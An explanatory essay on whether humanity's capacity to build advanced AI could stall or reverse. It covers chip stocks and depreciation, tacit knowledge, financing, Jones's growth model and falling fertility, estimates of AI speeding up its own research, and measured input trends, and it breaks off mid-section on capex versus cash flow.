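# Can humanity's capacity to build advanced AI stall or go backwards?

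## What the capacity to build AI consists of, and how it could grow, stall or shrink

AI-building capacity is the combined chips, factories, knowledge, skilled people, money and organisations with which humanity can produce advanced AI, meaning systems at or near the limit of what anyone can currently make. In the mid-2020s it has grown very fast. The part that outsiders can count best is compute, the computing work available for training and running AI models. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an essay from a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 alone. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, puts the expected 2026 capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta above $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. (Capital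 expenditure, or capex, is a company's spending on lasting assets such as data centres and chips.)

The question is whether this kind of growth will continue. Two other quantities resemble capacity, so it is easy to answer the question about one of them by mistake.

One is the ability of the best model that already exists. A trained model is a file of numbers, its weights, and a saved copy does not decay. If every AI company closed tomorrow, anyone who had kept a copy and enough working chips could run the model ten years later and get the same performance. So the ability of the best existing model can stay the same while the ability to build another one declines.

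How widely people use AI is distinct from the capacity to build it. Use can spread for years after building stops, as offices find more uses for the models they already have. Use and capacity are connected, since users' payments help to buy chips and the chips that train a model can also run it for users, but either can rise while the other falls.

Progress at the leading companies could also hide a stall for a while. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers and to other uses, such as choosing which advertisements and posts to show people. A leading laboratory could therefore keep adding compute for some time after the world's total had stopped growing, by taking a larger share.

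### Stocks, flows and an invented example

A stock is what exists at a moment, such as the chips in service on 1 January. A flow is what people add or lose over a period, such as the chips they buy or retire in a year. Depreciation is the share of a stock lost each year through wear, obsolescence, forgetting or departure. One rule connects them:

*next year's stock = this year's stock − depreciation + additions*

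Suppose the world has 100 units of chips in service. During the year their owners retire a fifth of them, 20 units, and buy 60 new ones. The stock ends the year at 100 − 20 + 60 = 140, which is growth of 40%. Here is what happens if they buy less:

| Units bought | Stock after a year | Change | Name for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 140 | +40% | growth at the old rate |
| 40 | 120 | +20% | slowdown |
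| 20 | 100 | 0 | stall |
| 10 | 90 | −10% | reversal |

In a slowdown, capacity still grows, but more slowly than before. In a stall, it stops growing for a year or more. In a reversal, it shrinks, and people have to relearn or rebuild before they can make something they could make before. Suppose there are 100 AI chips in use, and each year 20 are retired and 60 are bought. The stock would stall only if purchases fell by two thirds, to 20 a year, and would shrink only if they fell further. If purchases halved, chip sellers would see a crash in sales, but the stock would still grow by 10%.

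The cushion is temporary, though. Suppose purchases stay at 60 a year. The stock grows from 140 to 172, then to about 198, and gradually approaches 300, where annual retirements (a fifth of the stock) equal purchases. At that point, any cut in purchases makes the stock shrink. A boom therefore leaves behind a large stock that requires large purchases just to maintain.

Falling prices have the opposite effect. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If the buyers in the example hold their *spending* flat, they can buy 60 units in the first year, 78 in the second and about 101 in the third, and the stock keeps growing by roughly a third a year for as long as the price improvement lasts. Epoch AI therefore expects the stock of compute to grow for years even on flat spending, though it doubts that capex will keep growing rapidly. Read reports in *Among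 AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* that the Swiss bank UBS expects growth in the big cloud companies' capex to drop to 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028. That forecast describes a slowdown at most, because spending would still rise in both years.

### Chips and the factories that make them

The made-up figure of one fifth corresponds to a chip that lasts five years. People disagree about how long chips actually last, partly because they mean different things by "lifetime".

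The most vocal dispute is about accounting. Companies spread the cost of a chip over its assumed life, and SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) describes how Amazon lengthened the assumed life of its servers from three years to four in 2020. By 2025 Amazon was shortening it for some equipment, from six years to five (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). The investor Michael Burry thinks the large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Fortune (2025). He may be right, but his claim is about reported profit. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses over four years or $5,000 a year over eight, though the chip and its price are the same either way. He treats separately the question of how much a company must spend just to keep its position,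 which is much closer to the stock-and-flow rule.

Few graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common AI chips, need replacing in a given year. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites records from Delta, a computing system at the University of Illinois, where staff replaced 0.36% a year of the A100, an Nvidia chip launched in 2020, and 0.82% a year of its successor, the H100. Faults also reduce capacity by making GPUs temporarily unavailable. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied errors on Delta over 855 days and found that each group of GPUs was available 99.5% of the time. In the paper's simulation of larger systems, operators needed 5–20% more hardware than the work required, to cover for hardware that was down.

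Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* estimates a useful life of only one to three years, based partly on the view of an unnamed Google architect that heavy use would wear a GPU out in that time. The evidence for longer lives is stronger. The blogger Sean Goedecke cites a February 2026 claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business that the company had never retired an A100 server, and a claim by Google that it has run eight-year-old chips at full utilisation. Both companies sell computing time and have a reason to want long chip lives, so their claims call for some caution, but the Delta records also suggest that chips last longer than three years.

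A chip can stop adding to the capacity to build AI while it still works. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* points out that a chip is worth close to nothing once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output earns. The A100 still earns more than it costs to run. According to Zeoli, its rental price fell from $4.10 an hour in 2020 to between $1.02 and $1.58 six years later, against running costs of about $0.40. Chips have a shorter working life when used to build the most advanced models. Epoch AI looked at five chip designs, beginning with Nvidia's V100, and measured the time from each design's release to the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest of its day. The median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. A company that buys chips long after the design's release gets less time, because these figures are measured from the release date.

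A constant rate of one fifth is therefore too simple, and it overstates how quickly the stock would shrink if buying stopped, for two reasons. First, chips become obsolete largely because better ones arrive, so if the supply of new chips stopped, owners would have good reason to keep old ones running. Zeoli reports that when computing time grew scarce, the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026.

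Second, a fast-growing fleet consists mostly of new cards. Zeoli calculates that if the number of cards grows by 50% a year, 61% of them are two years old or younger, against 33% in a fleet of constant size. By the same arithmetic, if cards last six years, only about one in twenty cards in the growing fleet is in its last year. If all buying stopped, that fleet would shrink slowly at first and then faster, losing about 5% of its original number of cards in the first year, 7% in the second and more than a third in the sixth.

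Chip factories are also a stock, and their output adds to the stock of chips. Companies gain factory capacity by building plants and equipping them with machines. They lose it when machines wear out or become outdated, when a plant closes, or when its staff leave. Losing a factory doesn't affect existing chips but reduces the number added in each later year, so the damage takes time to appear. Finished chips also take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six.

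### Knowledge and the people who carry it

Written knowledge includes papers, chip designs, program code and model weights. People add to it by publishing, programming and training models. Copying costs almost nothing, so knowledge that many people hold is very hard to lose. An open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters for anyone to keep and run, is about as safe from loss as a digital file can be. Secret code and weights are easier to lose because they may be stored in only a few places and may disappear if their owner goes out of business or deletes them.

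Model weights can also be lost through neglect. Zeoli notes that in August 2025, eight years after the V100 launched, Nvidia dropped that generation of chips from the newest version of its programming software. The chips still worked, but anyone who wants to keep using them has to keep older software running too. Even people who have a model's weights and can run it may not know how to make the next one.

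Much of that second kind of knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but have not fully written it down. One example is a sense of why a large training run is going wrong. People acquire tacit knowledge by doing the work and by working beside someone who already has it. It is lost when they retire, die or change field without having taught anyone, and it fades when nobody practises it. No one has measured it well, so any estimate of how fast it is lost is a guess.

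The stock of skilled people grows when universities and companies train them and when people move into AI from other fields. It shrinks when they retire or change careers. A move between employers doesn't reduce humanity's total. For example, Meta's head of infrastructure, Santosh Janardhan, announced in November 2026 that he would step down. *Meta's Long-Time Head Of Infrastructure, Engineering Santosh Janardhan To Depart In 2027* (News India Times, 2026) reports that his successor had spent nearly two decades at Amazon's cloud business, and that Janardhan will stay for several months to help with the handover. The hire moved some know-how from Amazon to Meta, and an overlap like this is a common way to pass on knowledge that isn't written down.

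### Money and organisations

AI developers get money from customers, shareholders and lenders. Money is the part of their capacity that can disappear fastest, because a lender can change its mind in a week, while a data centre takes far longer to build or wear out. Developers are also becoming more dependent on outside money. Báo Mới's *Chi tiêu cho AI của các tập đoàn công nghệ lớn*, a Vietnamese news report on an analysis by the credit-rating agency Moody's, says six large American companies are on course to make about $800 billion of capital investments in 2026. Their cash flow after dividends was about $644 billion in the year to June. Weaker borrowers already faced harsh terms by late November, when Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* put the yield on bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, at almost 18%.

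Organisations turn the other parts into finished models. They take founders and managers years to build, and can be broken up by bankruptcies, mergers and mass departures. When a company fails, its chips pass to creditors and keep running under a new owner, but the team and its habits of working together may not survive. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so decisions by a few companies could greatly change how much compute the world adds.

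### When the parts move apart

These parts need not grow or shrink together. In the year after a financial crash, funding could fall by half while the number of chips in service rises, because suppliers are still delivering old orders, and researchers could publish as much as ever. The parts have no common unit and can't be added up, so the practical test of whether capacity as a whole has gone backwards is whether people can still build what they could build before.

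The scarcest input may limit how much the others can achieve. In November 2026 the US government tightened restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. According to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, the developer Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot AI warned that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. The large Chinese technology companies had money to spend, and Tencent alone had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, but Chinese factories could not make substitutes fast enough. The world as a whole loses less than China does, since other customers can presumably rent the same chips. How much the scarcest input limits development depends on how well other inputs can replace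 it, for instance whether more chips can make up for fewer researchers.

### What people expect

Six expectations about the path of AI-building capacity are in circulation, and some people hold more than one.

- Steady exponential growth. Forecasters who extend measured trends expect this, and one such trend is Epoch AI's estimate that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022.
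- Acceleration, because AI systems take over more of the work of building AI. Many researchers and executives at the leading AI companies expect it, as do some economists.
- Fast growth until physical and financial limits bite near 2030, then slower growth. Epoch AI's essay takes this view, unless AI itself starts to speed up the whole economy.
- Repeated boom and bust. Sceptical investors and some historians of technology expect it, and they can point to the AI winters, periods of several years in which funding for AI research and interest in it fell sharply.
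- Decline over decades, as populations shrink and leave fewer people to do research. Some growth economists, Charles Jones of Stanford among them, treat this as a serious possibility.
- A stop by political choice. Campaigners for a moratorium work towards one, and Reuters found investors weighing a much milder version, a slowdown in data-centre construction under tougher regulation, after the Democrats won the American midterm elections of November 2026.

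## What growth theory says about research that runs short of people or ideas

Two of those six expectations, acceleration and decline over decades, follow from one short equation with different numbers in it. Charles Jones published the equation in 1995, when economists were puzzling over why rich countries kept hiring more researchers without growing any faster. It covers only knowledge, leaving out chips and factories, and it ties the growth of knowledge to the number of people looking for new ideas:

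*growth rate of A* = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

A is the stock of knowledge, which economists usually measure by how much people can produce with it. L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When knowledge doubles, the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve falls to half if β is 1 and to an eighth if β is 3. The constant θ (theta) fits the equation to a particular field.

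Suppose the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n. Each year the extra researchers push the growth rate of knowledge up by a proportion λn, while the harder ideas push it down by β times that growth rate. When knowledge is growing fast, the second force is the stronger and growth slows. When knowledge is growing slowly, the first force is the stronger and growth picks up. The two balance at

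*long-run growth rate of A* = λn / β

If λ is 1, β is 3 and the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, knowledge grows by 1% a year in the long run. Economists call the model semi-endogenous because research inside the model produces the growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, which the model takes as given.

A one-off loss of researchers therefore does limited damage. If half of a field's researchers leave and the number remaining then grows at the old rate, with λ and β both at 1, knowledge grows more slowly for a while but its growth rate recovers. Knowledge ends up at half the level it would otherwise have reached. This is a level loss, as opposed to a growth loss, in which the growth rate stays lower.

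The best-known evidence that β is above zero comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020), which compares research effort with results in several fields. One is chipmaking, where Moore's law has the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years. By the time the paper was written, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over some twenty doublings, that is about 15% more researchers for each doubling, or a β of roughly 0.2 if λ is 1. In other fields β is much higher. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) draws on the same case studies and takes β to be about 3 for the economy.

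The chip industry kept up exponential progress for four decades by hiring more researchers, even as those researchers became steadily less productive. Under the model, that progress is at risk when the hiring stops.

### When researchers stop growing in number, or start to shrink

If λ and β are both 1, a fixed number of researchers adds the same amount of knowledge each year, however much they already have. Suppose a field's stock of knowledge is 100 and growing by 20% a year when the number of researchers stops growing. They continue to add 20 a year. After ten years the stock is 300, so adding 20 is growth of only 6.7%. After twenty years it is 500, and the growth rate is 4%.

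Suppose the stock of knowledge is 100 units and growing by 2% a year when the number of researchers begins to shrink by 1% a year. They add 2 units in the first year, and each year's addition is 1% smaller than the last. Even if the additions continue for ever, they total 2 ÷ 0.01 = 200 units, so the stock approaches but never exceeds 300 units, three times its starting level.

| Years | Knowledge, constant researchers | Growth rate | Knowledge, shrinking researchers | Growth rate |
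|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20% | 100 | 2% |
| 10 | 300 | 6.7% | 119 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 500 | 4% | 136 | 1.2% |
| 50 | 1,100 | 1.8% | 179 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 2,100 | 1% | 226 | 0.3% |
| 200 | 4,100 | 0.5% | 273 | 0.1% |

If the number of researchers stays constant, knowledge keeps growing, but ever more slowly. If the number shrinks, growth effectively stalls. Knowledge doesn't fall in either case because the equation has no term that reduces it.

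Knowledge can shrink only if it depreciates, meaning that people forget or lose some of it. Suppose people in the first field lose 2% of their knowledge each year. Once the stock reaches 1,000 units, the 20 new units each year only replace the losses, and knowledge stops growing. If the number of researchers then begins to shrink by 1% a year, the stock will eventually shrink by 1% a year as well. Jones leaves depreciation out of his model, but notes that with a shrinking population it would turn stagnant living standards into falling ones. The historical evidence on whether knowledge depreciates comes from technologies that people lost and had to relearn.

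AI progress may be unusually sensitive to a freeze in research effort. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply Jones's model to AI, with A as algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing needed to train a model to a given level falls. They estimate that A has tripled each year and that research effort, meaning people and the compute for their experiments, has roughly tripled too, which puts λ/β at about 1. If λ is 1 and research effort stopped growing, efficiency would roughly double in the first year instead of tripling, and in the tenth year it would gain only about 10%. Progress has been fast partly because the inputs have grown so fast, so a freeze would noticeably slow progress within a year or two.

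### A shrinking humanity

The number of researchers can grow faster than the population for a while, as more people get an education and a larger share of them go into research, but that share can't rise forever. Karnofsky's *One Cold Link* summarises another of Jones's papers, which attributes only 0.3 percentage points of America's recent 2% annual growth in income per person to population growth. The rest came mostly from sources that must eventually run out, such as rising levels of education.

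Jones's 2022 paper examines what happens if population growth turns negative. If productivity is growing by 1% a year when the population starts to shrink by 1% a year, then with a β of 2 or 3, income per person levels off at 60% to 90% above its starting level. Income also levels off in an older kind of model, where ideas don't get harder to find and a constant population produces exponential growth forever, though it first rises to 170% above its starting level. The stagnation therefore doesn't depend on ideas getting harder to find. In this outcome, which Jones calls the Empty Planet, living standards stop rising while the population shrinks towards zero.

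Parents in Jones's model decide how many children to have without counting the ideas those children might contribute to everyone else. A government could correct for this, for instance by subsidising births. But if it waits until productivity growth has fallen to about 0.1% a year, even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet, because each extra person then adds too little to a stock of knowledge that is already huge relative to the population. Jones says that none of this is a forecast.

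In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick write that humanity's fertility is likely already below replacement, the level of about 2.1 children per woman that keeps a population constant. They analysed 236 countries since 1950, separating a worldwide trend from each country's own. The worldwide trend peaked in 1978. Fertility is now falling because of the countries' own trends, of which 219 are negative and none is levelling off. Much of the fall has come in poor and middle-income countries, where many demographers had expected births to stay high for longer. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick see nothing in an economy that would push fertility back up, and they expect slow economic growth as a result.

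The two economists conclude with their best guesses for fertility, which Sawyer (2026) reproduces in *New Paper*: near 1 child per woman in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe. They allow that AI could change everything. A fertility rate near 1 makes each generation roughly half the size of the last, and East Asian factories produce most of the world's advanced chips.

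Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, goes further and predicts a pause in innovation lasting centuries. In *Shrinking Economies Don’t Innovate*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that people pick the easiest innovations first, but that this has been roughly offset in the past because a richer and more knowledgeable world is better at pursuing the harder ones. He concludes that the yearly rate of innovation has depended on the size of the world economy, so an economy that shrinks to half its peak will innovate at no more than half its peak rate. He also expects shrinkage to cause further shrinkage, because smaller markets lose economies of scale and owners keep patching complex systems that they would once have rebuilt.

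How much innovation is left before the pause? Hanson offers an estimate in Overcoming Bias' *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*. He supposes that the economy doubles every D years until it turns, then halves every H years for ever. Its total output after the turn is finite, and he asks how many years of continued growth would have produced the same total. The answer is

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

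The formula comes from setting what a growing economy produces in T years equal to what the shrinking one produces over all future time. If both start at size 1, the first total is (D/ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1) and the second is H/ln 2. Hanson takes D as 23.9 years, the recent average. If fertility settles at 1.48, the population halves every 60 years and T is about 43. Adding the 30 years of growth that he expects before the economy starts to shrink gives 73 years' worth of innovation at the recent pace. The total is 92 years' worth if fertility is 1.68, and 58 if it is 1.05.

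The middle estimate depends on when the economy turns. Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy* cites United Nations projections of a population peak in the 2080s. If the economy turned 60 years from now instead of 30, the middle estimate would rise from 73 years' worth to 103.

### Does innovation halt, or only slow?

Hanson writes that in a shrinking economy innovation "grinds to a halt". A commenter on the post objected that a smaller economy would innovate more slowly, but some innovation would continue as long as there were people. Hanson replied with Jones's result. He also argued that if total innovation so far is proportional to all past economic activity, the latest period accounts for a large fraction of the total in a growing economy, but a fraction that falls towards zero in a shrinking one. He then extended Jones's model to other inputs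 and found that an exponential decline in any single input is enough to halt innovation if investors adjust the others so that their returns stay constant.

The commenter is right that growth would still be positive at any particular date, and Hanson is right that it would approach zero. In the worked example, growth falls from 2% to 0.5% after about 70 years and to 0.1% after 200, so "halt" is a fair word only if the population decline lasts for centuries. Jones distinguishes a shrinking population from a small but steady one, since a steady population of one billion would keep adding ideas without limit, at an ever slower rate. In Overcoming Bias' *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, Hanson predicts that the decline will eventually end because communities with many children, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews, will outgrow everyone else. He describes something closer to a very long stall, with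 a late restart because innovation regains its old pace only when the economy regains its old size.

Another reader thinks Hanson has cause and effect partly backwards. The reader argues that innovation made population growth possible, and that better institutions could produce more innovation than we have today from a population a tenth the size. Hanson already says in the post that firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation locally without much success. That is a fair point about past policy, but it doesn't show that the number of people sets a fixed limit on innovation.

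A stronger reason for doubt is that the supply of researchers need not shrink as soon as the population does. According to the Jones paper that Karnofsky summarises, the world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers among more than 7 billion people. A tenfold rise in that share would offset a population decline of 1% a year for about 230 years. Much talent is unused. Women made up less than 12% of American inventors in 2016, and billions of people in poorer countries have had little chance to do research.

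NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* reports that Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues compared countries from 1950 to 2020, relating birth rates to output per working-age adult twenty years later. Falling birth rates were associated with higher output per worker and higher wages, perhaps because scarce labour encourages firms to invent ways to use less of it. Stone Center's *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth* (2026), an MIT summary of the same research, notes that the team also studied local labour markets in the United States.

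This is evidence against the idea that ageing countries must stagnate. It is much weaker evidence against Jones, whose argument concerns the whole population of the countries that produce ideas. Japan can have few children and still use inventions from America or China, so comparing countries can't show what happens when births fall everywhere and no other country is inventing more. The study covers decades when the world's population was growing.

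Hiring decisions and budgets, rather than population growth, will determine how many people work on AI over the next ten years. Population changes by around 1% a year, while the staff of the leading AI developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect. Over fifty or a hundred years, falling births could matter a great deal by limiting the pool of talent and the size of the economy that pays for chips.

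### Machines in place of researchers

Pethokoukis (2026), in *Is progress possible in an empty world?*, points out that the human population is declining just as AI is progressing rapidly. The L in the equation could stand for AI systems as well as people. Jones and Hanson both accept that AI could keep producing new ideas as the population falls, though Hanson doubts that human-level AI will arrive in time.

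To see what this would take, suppose that AI systems do the research, and that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises research effort by k%. Effort then grows along with knowledge, and the equation becomes

*growth rate of A* = θ × A^(λk − β)

If λk is smaller than β, growth still fades, though more slowly. If they are equal, knowledge grows exponentially even with no extra people. If λk is larger, so that (λ/β) × k > 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster and progress speeds up on its own. In the earlier example with constant researchers, a k of 0.5 would leave growth at 6.7% after twenty years instead of 4%, and a k of 1 would keep it at 20% forever.

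So a feedback loop alone is not enough to produce runaway growth. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an older essay from Am I Stronger Yet?, illustrates this with chip design. Engineers design chips with software that runs faster on better chips, but the loop has never run away because each round of improvement has returned too little.

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop for AI. They split k into two parts: how much algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and how much a higher score raises research effort. The index combines many test results into one score for each model. They estimate from past models that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points. With λ/β at 1, the condition holds if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

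To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI was of almost no use to engineers at the start of that period. Anthropic's staff later said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, which is below the threshold. At 15% a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

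This is decent evidence that AI was not yet accelerating its own development without growing inputs, but the margin is thin. The paper lists estimates of yearly algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold. If its calculation had used tenfold and changed nothing else, the threshold would have dropped to about 7% a point and the loop would have passed it. One of the lower estimates, 2.5-fold for the largest models, would instead raise the threshold to about 18%. Research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold recently, as laboratories devote more compute to AI coding, and that would raise the threshold further. The average also doesn't show the trend. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last 8 points, the average over those points would be 19% a point.

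Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is strengthening, since recent models have helped researchers far more than early ones did. Two of them wrote a note on the paper for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also start and then fade. If AI did half of the tasks in AI research and people did the rest, that would be loosely like doubling the number of researchers, and at 90% it would be like having ten times as many. The remaining human tasks would then limit the pace of research until AI could do those too. Algorithms can have the same problem. If a training method has two stages that each use half of the compute, and AI cut one stage's compute to zero, the method would become only twice as efficient.

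Compute is perhaps the most serious constraint, because many of the best algorithms help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if training compute grows with them. If compute stopped growing, capability would stall, however many ideas the AI systems produced. But developers may have found such algorithms only because they were scaling up, and they might find a different kind if compute were scarce. Better models also earn more revenue, which buys more compute. Counting this feedback loop would make acceleration easier to reach, though the loop works more slowly.

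### Original thinkers as the scarce input

All of these models add up research effort as though good researchers were roughly interchangeable. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on AI alignment, thinks the most important input is a rare kind of person who thinks originally about what intelligence is. He expects that AI able to transform the world as humans have done will come from combining a set of ideas about intelligence, each about as significant as gradient descent (the method by which neural networks learn from their errors) or the universal computer. In his view, these people find such ideas, and they often need one before they can see the next.

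Benson-Tilsen uses this against a common argument for fast progress, which is that developers are increasing compute and spending much faster than in most of AI's history, and so are passing quickly through the range of inputs that advanced AI might need. He accepts this logic only if *all* the necessary inputs are growing, and he thinks the number of original thinkers has grown far less than spending. Many newcomers to the field extend and scale up existing ideas, and they tend to think along the same lines. When one insight depends on another, extra people barely help, which corresponds to a λ close to zero in Jones's equation.

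He also doesn't think the success of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, settles the matter. He thinks their concepts come mostly from their training data, and doubts that they can adapt a concept to an unfamiliar situation the way people do. He is moderately confident in all this, and accepts that the necessary ideas may already exist.

If he is right, a financial crash might do less harm than the Jones model suggests, since most of the people it drove out of AI would not be the few likely to produce new ideas. But the field would also be fragile in a way that headcounts don't show, because losing a handful of people could remove most of its chance of a new idea.

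The results of 2025 and 2026 count against his view in two ways. First, existing ideas have kept producing progress. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen in close to a straight line with the logarithm of training compute across many orders of magnitude, with no sign so far of a limit that only a new concept could overcome. Second, AI systems have begun to show some of the judgement that he considers scarce. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which reviewers rated AI-generated ideas for AI research highly relative to human ones, and an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models of 2025.

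None of these results is an idea on the scale of gradient descent. Trehan and Chopra, whom the same paper cites, reviewed four attempts at autonomous research in 2026 and found weaknesses in both taste and execution. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the results of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. Each 1% gain took them roughly 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed. The AI agents have made only small contributions so far, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*.

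Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI will speed up work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, well before it produces major breakthroughs. If so, Benson-Tilsen could be right that ideas are missing but wrong about how far developers can get without them. His claim is hard to test because nobody has counted the original thinkers or knows how many ideas are missing. A shortage of either might not show up in spending, headcounts or test scores until existing methods stopped improving.

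## How fast the inputs to AI have grown, and what limits them

The best-measured input to AI is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, the training compute of the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval four- to sixfold), or roughly 10,000-fold in all. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as having the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

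Most other inputs have grown more slowly. The data centre figures below come from Epoch AI, including its *AI data centers*. Cunningham and colleagues collected the estimates for staff and algorithms.

| Input | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, largest language models | since 2020 | 5× |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2023 | about 6× |
| The same | since 2024 | 2.5× |
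| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | since August 2024 | 3.3× (doubles every 7 months) |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | since mid-2024 | 2.3× (doubles every 10 months) |
| Chip performance per dollar | since 2023 | 1.5× |
| Staff of the leading developers | 2023–2025 | 2–3× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | recent years | about 3× (estimates run from 1.5× to 10×) |

The clearest slowdown is in chip sales, where growth fell from sixfold to 2.5-fold after the first rush to buy Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but that slowdown isn't statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

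Training compute can't outgrow chip sales forever. If it grows fivefold a year while sales grow 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of new chips doubles each year. That share still has room to grow, since Epoch AI estimates that final training runs made up only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Developers have also made training runs longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI thinks runs may stop getting longer around 2027. Beyond a certain length, a developer does better to start later with better chips and methods.

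The estimates for algorithms vary so much partly because there may be no single rate. Ege Erdil, who worked on several of these estimates at Epoch AI, points out that the measured saving depends on the size of the model, since many improvements don't help small models.

### Two measures of what the models can do

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score, taking account of how hard each test is. Epoch AI works out the difficulty by comparing the results of models tested on several of them. As Globaia explains, the scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to 130 and GPT-5's to 150, and places other models relative to those two. A score is therefore informative only in comparison with another model's, and earlier scores can shift by a few points when new models are added.

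The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that training improved by 6 points a year. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026. That rise of 16 points in 13 months shows no slowdown in 2025 or 2026. But scores have tended to rise with training compute, so they would probably rise more slowly if compute grew more slowly.

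METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which cut the recent values by up to 20%.

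In spring 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", meaning it succeeds half of the time on tasks of that length. METR warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs enough tasks that are too long for the model to complete. When a model passes nearly all of them, a few results on the longest tasks can move the estimate by many hours. The horizons show no slowdown up to early 2026, but they can't show whether one has happened since.

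### Why the spending must stop multiplying

In June 2026 Epoch AI compared the capital expenditure (capex) of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before it invests. Capex was growing by 70% a year and cash flow by 23%, and the two trends crossed in the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter all of them but Oracle did together spend about $25 billion more than they brought in, according to a broker's note in 中金在线's *中信建投：AI算力投入与商业化形成联动 继续看好网安、国产GPU及SaaS* (2026).

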